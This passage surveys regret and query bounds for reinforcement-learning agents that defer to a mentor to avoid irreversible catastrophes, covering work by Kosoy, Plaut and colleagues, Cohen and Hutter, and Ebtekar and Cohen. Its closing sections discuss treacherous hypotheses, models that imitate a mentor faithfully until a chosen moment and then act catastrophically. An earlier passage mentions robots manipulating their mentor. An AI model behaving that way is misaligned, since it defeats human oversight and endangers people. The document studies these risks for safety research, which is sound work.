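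*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) then replaced the soft maximiser with the sane mentor. The agent can now see its rewards, and the environment is a finite MDP. The regret bound over n steps rises from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4), or from 10,000 to 31,600 for a million steps, ignoring constants, but the mentor can be lazy or choose almost at random among safe actions.

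In a comment on that post, Michael Cohen objected that a step in one proof assumes the agent can reach every state from the start, so the result might apply only to environments where every state is reachable from every other. The objection seems mistaken, because the assumption excludes only states the agent can never reach, and the agent can reach a trap. The robot, for example, can reach the stairwell from the corridor even though it cannot get back.

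A more serious limitation is how much the mentor has to know. Both forum essays allow for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor's signals stop being reliable, for example because someone has sabotaged the phone line or the robot has manipulated the mentor. But they assume that the mentor never leads the robot from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for humans, because it requires a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. The essay on soft maximisers also considers a mentor who is uncertain about the environment. The robot's performance then approaches the best possible given the mentor's beliefs, so the robot isn't protected from a dangerous staircase if the mentor doesn't know about the danger.

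### Does any chance of a trap mean linear regret?

A mentor that is a soft maximiser takes every action with positive probability, including the fatal ones. Another commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concluded that the agent must have linear regret, because an agent that relies on such a mentor has some positive probability of falling into a trap, and a fall adds regret proportional to the remaining time.

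Kosoy replied that this is correct for a single fixed policy, but that the theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon t, which Kosoy calls a metapolicy. Both the agent and the mentor become more careful as t grows, so the chance of a fall, p(t), goes to zero, and the expected loss, p(t) · t, can be sublinear. For example, if p(t) = t^(−1/3), the expected loss is 10,000 over a million steps and 1,000,000 over a billion, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

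Each member of the family still has linear regret if it runs far beyond its own horizon. The doubling trick does not help, because the chance of falling during its early blocks is fixed, and a robot that has fallen is still in the stairwell when the next block begins. In *Entropic Regret I*, by contrast, Kosoy reports that the theorems for environments without traps have anytime versions, whose regret is larger by only a constant factor.

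The 2019 algorithm has the same limitation even though its mentor never takes a fatal action. Its risk comes from discarding the true hypothesis, and the designer reduces that risk by choosing a smaller η for a longer horizon. With a perfectly sane mentor, an agent can avoid this risk altogether by using only actions the mentor has already taken in the same state. Such an agent could keep delegating at a decreasing rate without knowing the horizon in advance, so for small state spaces, the need to know the horizon also looks like an artifact. But if the mentor can make a fatal mistake with some fixed probability, no such rule removes the linear loss.

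### Asking for a trial run instead of an action

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the learner request a different kind of help. Only when it needs help, the learner specifies a policy, and an outside source runs that policy and reports the resulting transitions. For the parcel robot, someone might test the policy in an accurate simulator or on an expendable robot. In a large class of MDPs with irreversible moves, the algorithm has what Maillard and colleagues call active regret of order √T and requests only on the order of log T transitions. In experiments on small grid worlds, it outperformed R-Max and UCRL, two standard exploration algorithms.

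The table compares the orders of growth at a horizon of 10^8 steps, ignoring constants and, in the regret column, logarithms.

| Setting | Regret | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-maximising mentor, rewards hidden from the agent | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| Sane mentor, rewards visible | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Rollouts of the learner's own policy | 10,000 | 18 |
| No traps and no help | 10,000 | 0 |

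With rollouts, regret has the same order as in an environment without traps, so irreversible moves do not force a higher rate if the learner has the right kind of outside information. But rollouts require running a possibly fatal policy where failure does no harm, which may be impossible for spacecraft or surgery.

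## What does asking for help cost when no situation repeats?

With eight states, the parcel robot could keep a note of what its mentor did in each one. If its loads can have any weight, it will almost never meet the same weight twice, so its notes are useful only if an answer about one load also applies to similar loads. Plaut, Zhu and Russell work out how many questions such a robot has to ask to avoid catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.

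### Survival as a product

Suppose at each step the robot receives a load of weight x, between 0 and 1, and takes it upstairs by the ramp or the lift. The wrong choice may wreck the robot. The robot's payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of surviving the whole run, and regret is the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the robot's.

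Small risks compound when payoffs are multiplied instead of added. A robot with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 10,000 steps loses only 10 units from the sum, but the product, its chance of surviving the run, is almost zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell nevertheless show that if the robot's payoff never exceeds the mentor's, the gap between the robot's product and the mentor's is at most the gap between their sums. To prove that the gap between the products is small, it is therefore enough to show that the sum of all losses is small.

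The robot never observes its payoffs, because in practice people can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, which show it the mentor's action for the current load.

To carry an answer over from one load to another, the robot relies on an assumption called local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action at weight x and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a at that weight. There must be a constant L such that, for any two weights x and x′,

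|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

The left side is the change in payoff if the robot, at weight x, copies what the mentor did at x′. If L = 1 and the mentor took the ramp at 0.500, then taking the ramp at 0.503 is at most 0.003 worse than whatever the mentor would do there. If n numbers describe each situation, the distance between two situations is the straight-line distance in n dimensions.

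Whether this is plausible depends on how situations are described. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped between those sizes, size alone would be a bad description, and a better one would place the two cases far apart. The robot must be able to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its notes, but it does not need to know L or have the description itself.

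### Why a robot that seldom asks is almost sure to fail

Even with local generalization, a robot's worst-case regret tends to 1 if its number of queries grows more slowly than T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this lower bound holds even when loads arrive uniformly at random and the robot knows L and all the future weights in advance.

The proof divides the range of weights into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which route is safe there. The safe route has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The other route's payoff is also 1 at both edges, but falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since neither route is dangerous at the edges, neighbouring sections can have different safe routes without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about any other.

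The number of sections, f, must be much larger than the number of queries, Q, so that the robot has to guess in most sections and guesses wrong about half the time. But more sections also make the dips shallower. With f = T, even a robot that was wrong at every step would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61 percent for L = 1. The proof therefore sets f at about √(QT), which is far above Q and far below T whenever Q grows more slowly than T. The robot then makes a number of mistakes proportional to T, many of which lower its chance of survival by on the order of L/f, so its overall chance of survival is about e^(−cLT/f) for some constant c. This tends to zero as T grows. It is an average over the coin tosses, so under some fixed arrangement of safe routes the robot's chance of survival must be at least as low.

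For a fixed number of steps, setting f = 2Q gives a harsher example. If the loads visit all sections evenly, the robot's chance of survival is at most about e^(−LT/(32Q)). The table shows this upper bound for a million steps, L = 1 and a mentor who always survives.

| Queries allowed | Best possible chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 73% |
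| 500,000 | 94% |

Only the ratio T/Q matters in this formula, so the mentor has to answer on a fixed share of steps to keep the risk constant as the run gets longer.

### Mentors who follow a learnable rule

The problem comes from the coin tosses, because a mentor who follows them has a separate rule for each section. The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations that can be chosen so that the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions across them. The class of threshold rules, which use the ramp up to some weight and the lift above it, has VC dimension 1, because no threshold rule sends a lighter load by lift and a heavier one by ramp. The class of rules that use the lift within some interval of weights and the ramp elsewhere has VC dimension 2. For the coin-tossing mentors, the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit as T does.

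The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the opponent chooses each situation in turn and its answers must all fit some policy in the class. It is infinite for thresholds, because the opponent can present a load of 0.5, declare the learner's guess wrong, and keep doing the same with the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be.

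A class with finite Littlestone dimension is learnable whatever situations arise. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "σ-smooth", meaning that no region is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.1 and a uniform reference distribution, the probability that a load falls within a given range of width one millionth is at most one in 100,000, so the opponent cannot keep placing loads in an ever narrower range.

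Under either condition, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose regret tends to zero while its queries become a vanishing share of all steps. With two possible actions, it works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on a finite list of policies, at least one of which nearly matches the mentor's.
2. At each step, with probability p, ask the mentor as a spot check and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
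3. On other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest situation in the notes where the mentor took that same action. If it is more than a distance r away, ask the mentor, follow the answer and write it down. Otherwise take the proposed action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, and they limit how often the robot's proposal is wrong. Step 4 limits the loss from a wrong proposal. The robot acts on a proposal only if the mentor took the same action in a situation within distance r, so the loss is at most L · r.

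Suppose the robot runs for a million steps and a single number describes each load. The algorithm then sets p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot makes about 100 wrong proposals, each adding at most 0.0001 to its regret, for a total of about 0.01. The spot checks take 100,000 queries. Unfamiliar loads take only about 10,000, because that is how many points fit between 0 and 1 at a spacing of r. The mentor therefore spends most of its time on routine checks rather than unfamiliar loads.

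In n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, that means regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 queries. Both bounds worsen with dimension because the number of points needed to cover the space to within a distance r grows like (1/r)^n. To stay within its budget, the ten-dimensional robot has to treat anything within a distance of 0.27 as familiar. It would need 10^42 steps to reduce regret to 0.01.

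The constants matter even in one dimension. The bound on wrong proposals includes a factor of twice the logarithm of the list's length, which is 52 for the interval rules' list of about 170 billion policies. This factor raises the guaranteed regret bound at a million steps from 0.01 to about 0.52, before counting the small mismatch between the list and the mentor. With the factor included, the bound falls to 0.01 at about 670 billion steps.

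### From surviving to earning reward

A robot can survive a million steps without delivering anything. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets can keep both its regret and its queries sublinear. Plaut and colleagues showed that it can in the second paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They use three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

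The first starts from any learner that sees the correct action after every step. It shows that learner only a random sample of about k steps out of T, an approach called label-efficient prediction. If the original learner makes R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) · R(k) in T steps. Because the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, R(k) is at most d for a class of finite Littlestone dimension d, however large k is. With T = 1,000,000, k = 31,600 and d = 2, the robot makes at most about 63 mistakes.

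The second reduction adds the distance check from the earlier algorithm. Any learner that makes few mistakes can supply the proposals, and if it makes at most M mistakes, the catastrophe regret is at most L · r · M. In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues set r = 0.001 for a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 32 mistakes then give a regret of at most about 0.03.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns reward. Compared with a mentor who starts from the same state, the robot can fall behind by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, or by reaching worse states. The proof bounds the second kind of loss by treating a departure from where the mentor's actions would have led as the "catastrophe". If the chance of such a departure over the whole run is 0.03, and a departure loses at most the reward of all T steps, the expected loss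 is at most 0.03T. Regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret. The argument requires a catastrophe bound that holds for every payoff function at once, and the algorithm has one because it never observes payoffs.

Local generalization must now hold for the transition probabilities. If the robot copies what the mentor did in a state at distance r, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most L · r. With n dimensions, regret and the number of queries are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table compares the two papers at a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

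| Dimensions | Catastrophe regret, 2024 | Queries, 2024 | Catastrophe regret, 2025 | Queries and MDP regret, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 0.32 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the guarantee allows the robot to lose more than half of the available reward while asking for help on more than half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

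As far as Plaut, Zhu and Russell know, it is still the first guarantee of sublinear regret for MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. The earlier results of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues assume finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the rollout bounds depend on a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts are linear in T.

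Irreversibility itself may add little to regret here. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko studied infinite-state MDPs under a similar smoothness assumption, but with every mistake recoverable. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound from that study has the same exponent as their own, (2n+1)/(2n+2). The two bounds use different measures of regret, though, because Plaut and colleagues compare the robot only with its mentor.

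### Which assumptions can go?

The impossibility proof shows that local generalization is not enough without a learnable class. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that a learnable class is not enough by itself. In their example, the mentor uses the lift only for loads in one narrow interval of weights, and a single departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The class has VC dimension 2, and the weights are drawn uniformly at random. If the interval is hidden in one of 31,600 sections of the range and the robot can ask the mentor 1,000 times, it has about a 3 percent chance of finding the interval. Over a million steps, about 32 loads will fall in the interval. A robot that has not found it will almost certainly take one of those loads by ramp or use the lift for a load outside the interval, so the overall failure rate is about 97 percent.

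Another assumption might replace local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention Bayesian inference, which they avoided because it is often intractable. An earlier forum post, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, took a related approach, assuming that the learner's beliefs about the risk of catastrophe contain some grain of truth. It obtained sublinear regret with a sublinear number of exploration steps, although its bounds are not tight.

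It is not known whether smoothness is needed. A finite VC dimension might be enough even if an opponent chooses every situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that it is enough for some classes, including thresholds, which cannot be learned against such an opponent in the standard online model. Thresholds are learnable in their setting because an opponent who keeps narrowing the range can cause mistakes only near the threshold, where local generalization limits the harm.

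The mentor also has to be very reliable. A mentor who fails with probability one in ten million per step survives a million steps 90 percent of the time. With a failure probability of one in 100,000, the mentor survives only 0.005 percent of the time, so a robot can have almost no regret and still be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products instead, which amounts to measuring their ratio. A regret of 0.03 then means that the robot's chance of survival is typically about 3 percent lower than the mentor's, however low the mentor's is. This version requires every payoff to stay above some positive minimum.

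The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be the perfect distance measure, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem. For text, one candidate is an embedding, which represents each passage as a point in space. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies an agent that receives users' questions as such points, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and either asks an expert for the right label or guesses it from the expert's earlier answers. But embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. With 768, a common number, the 2024 formulas give a regret of 0.99 and about 996,000 queries in a million steps. The actual regret and number of queries could be much lower if the situations lie close to a surface of few dimensions, because the agent only has to cover the region it visits.

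*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor. The agent faces a bandit problem in which losses can be irreparable, and it may abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Abstaining avoids the two-door problem only because it is safe in this setting. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation may have no safe way to abstain.

### Are the exponents the best possible?

Neither paper proves a lower bound for learnable mentors. The published exponents can be improved without changing the algorithm, because the second reduction lets the designer choose the number of spot checks k and the distance r separately. In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues use 31,600 spot checks and r = 0.001, so unfamiliar loads lead to about 1,000 queries. Reducing r to 1/31,600 raises those 1,000 queries to 31,600. Total queries roughly double, but catastrophe regret falls from 0.03 to 0.001.

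In general, splitting Q queries equally between the two purposes gives catastrophe regret of order T/Q^(1+1/n), up to logarithms. For MDPs, the same adjustment lowers the order of both regret and queries from T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) to T^(2n/(2n+1)). At a million steps, this order falls from 31,600 to 10,000 in one dimension, but only from 534,000 to 518,000 in ten.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove the same trade-off in one dimension in an appendix, using a simpler method with explicit constants. The robot divides the scale into short buckets, asks once in each bucket and reuses the answer there. After using a bucket for a certain number of steps, the robot splits it in two and asks again. With a threshold mentor, L = 1 and a million steps, the robot is guaranteed to make at most 100,000 queries and have a regret of at most 0.01, whatever loads arrive. The main algorithm's formula gave the same figure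 only with its constants left out.

A variation on the impossibility proof suggests that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. Suppose the mentor uses the ramp everywhere except in one randomly chosen section out of 2Q, where the ramp's payoff dips slightly. With Q queries, the robot has at most an even chance of finding that section. If it misses the section, it loses about L/(8Q) on each of T/(2Q) visits. Its expected regret is therefore at least about LT/(32Q²), as long as this is well below 1. The same argument with a small box in n dimensions gives regret of order T/Q^(1+1/n). This matches the adjusted upper bound up to constants and logarithms, so the trade-off looks unavoidable for classes that contain all intervals or boxes.

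Therefore, for such classes, total regret can tend to zero only if the number of queries grows faster than T^(n/(n+1)). At a million steps, this threshold is 1,000 in one dimension and about 285,000 in ten. In an MDP where the dip leads to a trap, each unit of catastrophe regret reduces total reward by an amount proportional to T. By the same argument, T^(2n/(2n+1)) is then the lowest order that regret and queries can both achieve.

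Other classes can require far fewer questions. Suppose the mentor chooses between ramp and lift by a single weight threshold, and the loads' weights are uniformly random. The robot then needs to ask only when a load's weight falls between the heaviest load it has seen the mentor take by ramp and the lightest it has seen the mentor take by lift. That gap shrinks quickly, so the robot asks about 27 times in a million steps, on average, and always matches the mentor's choice.

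## What does deference cost an agent that considers every computable world?

A robot that asks about unfamiliar loads needs a reliable measure of how similar two loads are, and a robot with ten floor plans needs the correct plan to be among them. A Bayesian agent needs neither if its prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, with a weight of about 2^(−n) for a program of n bits. Situations don't have to repeat, and the rules of the building can change over time. The drawback is that the true environment starts with a tiny prior weight, w, which is about 8 × 10^(−31) if its shortest program has 100 bits.

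It matters a lot whether a bound grows with ln(1/w) or with 1/w. In this example, ln(1/w) is about 69, which a robot can usually tolerate, while 1/w is about 10^30.

Three constructions add a mentor to an agent that considers every computable world, partly because a Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon on its own. No computer could run these constructions exactly over all programs, so their theorems measure reward and the mentor's time rather than computing time.

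### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with a pessimism setting β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent selects its most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it needs a rule for when to defer to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers one time in five.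 It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, such as someone opening a certain valve in the boiler room. For any event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the robot, and not the mentor, is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c · w). Here c is the prior weight of a twin world divided by that of the true world. The twin is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the twin has a thousandth of the true world's prior weight, c is 0.001.

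The proof goes as follows:

- Until E happens, the two worlds make the same predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of their weights.
- If the twin is among the worlds the robot plans for, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The robot prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none it calls the mentor.
- The protection can fail only if the twin's weight drops to 1 − β or below. For a β close enough to 1, the true world's weight would have to fall far below where it started. The chance that it ever falls to w/m is at most 1/m.

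Suppose w is 2^(−100) and the event adds 20 bits to the description of the world, so c is 2^(−20). To keep the risk at 1 percent, the designer must set 1 − β to about 7.5 × 10^(−39), and the robot must plan for worlds it considers almost that unlikely. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every choice at first, so that the evidence raises w. If w reached one half, setting 1 − β to about 5 × 10^(−9) would be enough.

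No one knows how much of the mentor's time this takes. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the value of the robot's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, but they give no rate for either. Ebtekar and Cohen describe one obstacle, which is that a Bayesian agent's confidence in a statement about its whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

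Another limit of the theorem is that it covers only unprecedented events that the robot itself causes. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However high β is, the robot ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. The moment the observer becomes that sure is an unprecedented event, and with β close to 1 the robot is very unlikely to cause it. The mentor must therefore usually toss the deciding head. In the same way, a mentor who would never start a disaster might complete one that the robot has nearly finished.

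### Acting only where plausible mentors agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, leave out rewards and have the agent imitate its mentor. The prior now covers models of the mentor, and w is the weight it gives the true one. At each step the imitator ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

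Suppose the robot keeps two models. One gives the ramp a probability of 0.7 and the lift 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The robot takes the ramp with probability 0.4, takes the lift with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. As the models it keeps come to agree, the robot asks less often.

Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step and A for the number of actions. Theorem 1 states that the expected sum of θ³ over the infinite run is at most

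A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

A second theorem shows that the imitator has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping the true model. To keep that chance small, the designer must set α well below w, which makes the first bound grow as 1/w^4.

The bound on the number of questions is large even when the true model starts with a weight of 1 percent. For the risk of dropping that model to be at most 1 percent, α must be 0.0001, and with four actions the bound on the sum of cubes is then about 10^16. The expected number of questions in T steps is therefore at most about 213,000 × T^(2/3), which is less than T only after about 10^16 steps, or 300 million years at one step per second.

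In a toy simulation, the imitator asked far fewer questions than Theorem 1 allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Twelve features describe the clients' tastes, each with three possible settings, which makes about half a million possible mentors. With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Three steps in eight bring a request from a client, so the imitator asked on about 4 percent of the requests. If the models start with equal weights, the bound in Theorem 1 is 6 × 10^19 questions for the same run.

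The number of questions matters for safety as well as for the mentor's time. While the robot keeps the true model, its own probability of taking an action never exceeds the mentor's, but when it asks, the mentor may also choose that action, which raises the total probability. In the ramp example, if the first model is the true one, the lift is chosen with probability 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 instead of 0.3. In general, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor were acting, and these factors multiply over the run.

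So something the mentor would never do stays impossible, but something the mentor would do once in a million runs may become much more likely. The paper's bound for rare events is very weak. With the figures above and a million steps, it is below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about e^(−2,000,000,000).

### An imagined loss that makes novelty unattractive

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected reward rather than planning for the worst case. Its caution comes from its prior, which allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect ordinary rewards, anything new could, by its own beliefs, raise its reward only a little but lower it a great deal.

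A plan's value is a discounted average of the agent's future rewards, so it lies between −L and 1. A mentor chooses the action whenever the agent's best plan has a value of −1 or lower. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever under its best plan, that plan's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at about a million, a probability of two in a million is enough for the mentor to choose the action.

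Such a chance arises at moments with low stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the robot's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. "Halt when the robot first enters the basement" is a short program. To halt at the 5,000th visit, a program must also contain the number 5,000, and most ordinary moments have no short description. Because the prior covers every program, it includes worlds that behave normally until some short program halts and then give a reward of −L from then on. The shorter the program, the more weight such a world has, and past experience is no evidence against it because the program has not halted before.

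Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the optimising policy therefore never causes the event before a mentor has done so. The same L also covers every event with a smaller K. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this condition does not depend on how complex the true environment is.

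Mentors also take over at random to show the robot strategies it would not try by itself. At step t, a takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, around the millionth step, a takeover begins about once in 100 steps and lasts 230 steps, so a mentor is in charge about 70 percent of the time. Around step 10^12, this falls to about 4 percent.

In return, Ebtekar and Cohen can give a rate. At each step they compare the robot's value with the best mentor's value from the same point, and they show that the squared shortfalls add up to order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithm. Squaring shrinks shortfalls smaller than 1, so the shortfalls themselves could add up to order T^(5/6). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the squares would total 10,000 and the shortfalls could total 100,000. Each comparison starts from the robot's current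 situation, so harm already done does not count.

### The price of excluding an event

Deferrals for safety are separate from the random takeovers. Their expected number over the whole infinite run is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

The proof bounds how much probability the robot gives to negative rewards over the whole run. Each time the robot gives some probability to a negative next reward and receives an ordinary one, the worlds that predicted the loss become less credible. As a result, these probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w) on average. The value can reach −1 only if the discounted chance of negative rewards is at least 1/L, so each deferral adds at least 1/L to the sum of these discounted chances. The bound on that sum is larger than ln(1/w) by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the robot looks ahead over an effective horizon of that many steps.

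To exclude every event that a 20-bit program can recognise, the designer must set L to 2^20, or about 1.05 million, ignoring C. With γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound is 1.05 million × 100 × 69.3, or about 7.3 billion deferrals. The table gives the same calculation for other values of K. Its last column shows how long the robot must run before the regret theorem, with a single mentor, guarantees anything.

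| K | Safety deferrals, at most | At one deferral per second | Steps before the regret bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 million | 82 days | 3 × 10^25 |
| 20 | 7.3 billion | 230 years | 3 × 10^43 |
| 30 | 7.4 trillion | 236,000 years | 3 × 10^61 |

The deferral bound depends far more on the event's complexity than on the environment's. Adding a bit to the true world's program raises the bound by 1 percent, whereas adding a bit to the event's description doubles it. The regret bound contains L², so the last column grows by a factor of 64 per bit. Twenty bits is very little, since only about a million programs have that length. A usable description of "the robot damages something valuable" would presumably need far more, and the unknown constant C comes on top of that.

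Some of this deference, including its exponential growth in K, is unavoidable for any agent with the same guarantee. Consider the event "this is step 5,000", which a short program can recognise. Whoever acts at step 5,000 causes it, so an agent that never causes a simple event before a mentor does must let a mentor act then. The same goes for every step whose number has a short enough description. Describing a number n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. For K = 20, ignoring constants, a mentor must therefore act on each of the first 6,500 steps, and in general on at least about 2^K/K² steps.

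The true minimum is somewhere between 6,500 and 7.3 billion. Novelty can explain only a small part of the upper figure. For a given history, the chances that a random program halts at each moment add up to less than 1, so with L = 2^20 at most about 500,000 moments can be novel enough for the safety theorem to require a deferral.

The example of step 5,000 also shows why the agent loses harmless novelty along with the dangerous kind: the construction does not distinguish between them. If no mentor can deliver 100 parcels in an hour, delivering the hundredth parcel within an hour is still a simple event, so with a large enough L the robot hands over control just before that delivery. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot reach a level of performance beyond its mentors' if a simple program can recognise that level. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided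 someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

An event still counts as novel until mentors have caused it many times. By the paper's formula, if L is 2^30 and K + C is 20, mentors must cause an event at least 37 times before the optimising policy may cause it. A smaller L would reduce that number but would also leave more dangerous events unguarded.

### Do the questions have to grow with 1/w?

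Michael Cohen announced the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how the number of questions depends on the prior weight of the true mentor model. The concern was treacherous hypotheses, which predict the mentor correctly until some well-chosen moment and then predict something catastrophic. A program could do this if it simulated an agent with aims of its own.

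Christiano described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses lead to the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from all the rest. The robot cannot tell whether the hypothesis that differs from the other N − 1 is wrong or is the only correct one. To be safe it has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano thought that for a realistic model of a person, w might be below 2^(−10^14).

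Cohen agreed that the algorithm does no better than this and that the proved bound is worse. At least part of the excess is an artifact. If the mentor never acts at random and the designer knows a lower limit on w, the robot can discard every hypothesis below that limit and ask whenever two of the remaining ones disagree. If the limit is exact, at most 1/w hypotheses remain and each answer eliminates at least one, so the robot asks fewer than 1/w questions. For mentors who do act at random, nobody in the discussion knew whether the fourth power is necessary. Cohen was 75 percent confident that the weak bound on catastrophes comes from the proof, not the algorithm.

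Cohen also considered the hard case unrealistic. Most wrong models are bad at prediction, and a single answer may eliminate half their weight. A hundred such answers would raise the probability of the correct model from 2^(−100) to about one half, and ten more would raise it to 99.9 percent. That leaves the competent but treacherous models, so the ratio of their weight to the correct model's weight is ultimately what matters.

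The two disagreed about the size of this ratio. Christiano pointed out that if models are a trillion bits long, the correct one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, and a ratio of 2^100 would make the approach unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. To confirm Cohen's guess, someone would have to prove that treachery adds complexity, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, another 2021 forum post, states that nobody knows how to do this.

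Even a high ratio need not mean many questions. Cohen noted that a single treacherous model with a thousand times the weight of the truth leads to only one question, because the robot asks as soon as that model deviates. The robot asks many questions only if many treacherous models deviate at different moments. Christiano thought, without proof, that there would be many such models, since one could pad a short treacherous program with useless bits in about 2^100 ways. Cohen replied, also without proof, that deviating at different moments would benefit the treacherous models as a group but none of them individually, so many would deviate at the same opportune moment and one question would rule them all out.

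Kosoy proposed an algorithm whose cost depends on the ratio. It assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that never predict at random. It also assumes that the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all treacherous hypotheses together have at most ε. The robot discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ and, at each decision, adds up the weight of the hypotheses that support each action. It takes an action if that action leads by more than ε or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other one. Otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε means that the robot would have chosen the same action using the trustworthy hypotheses alone.

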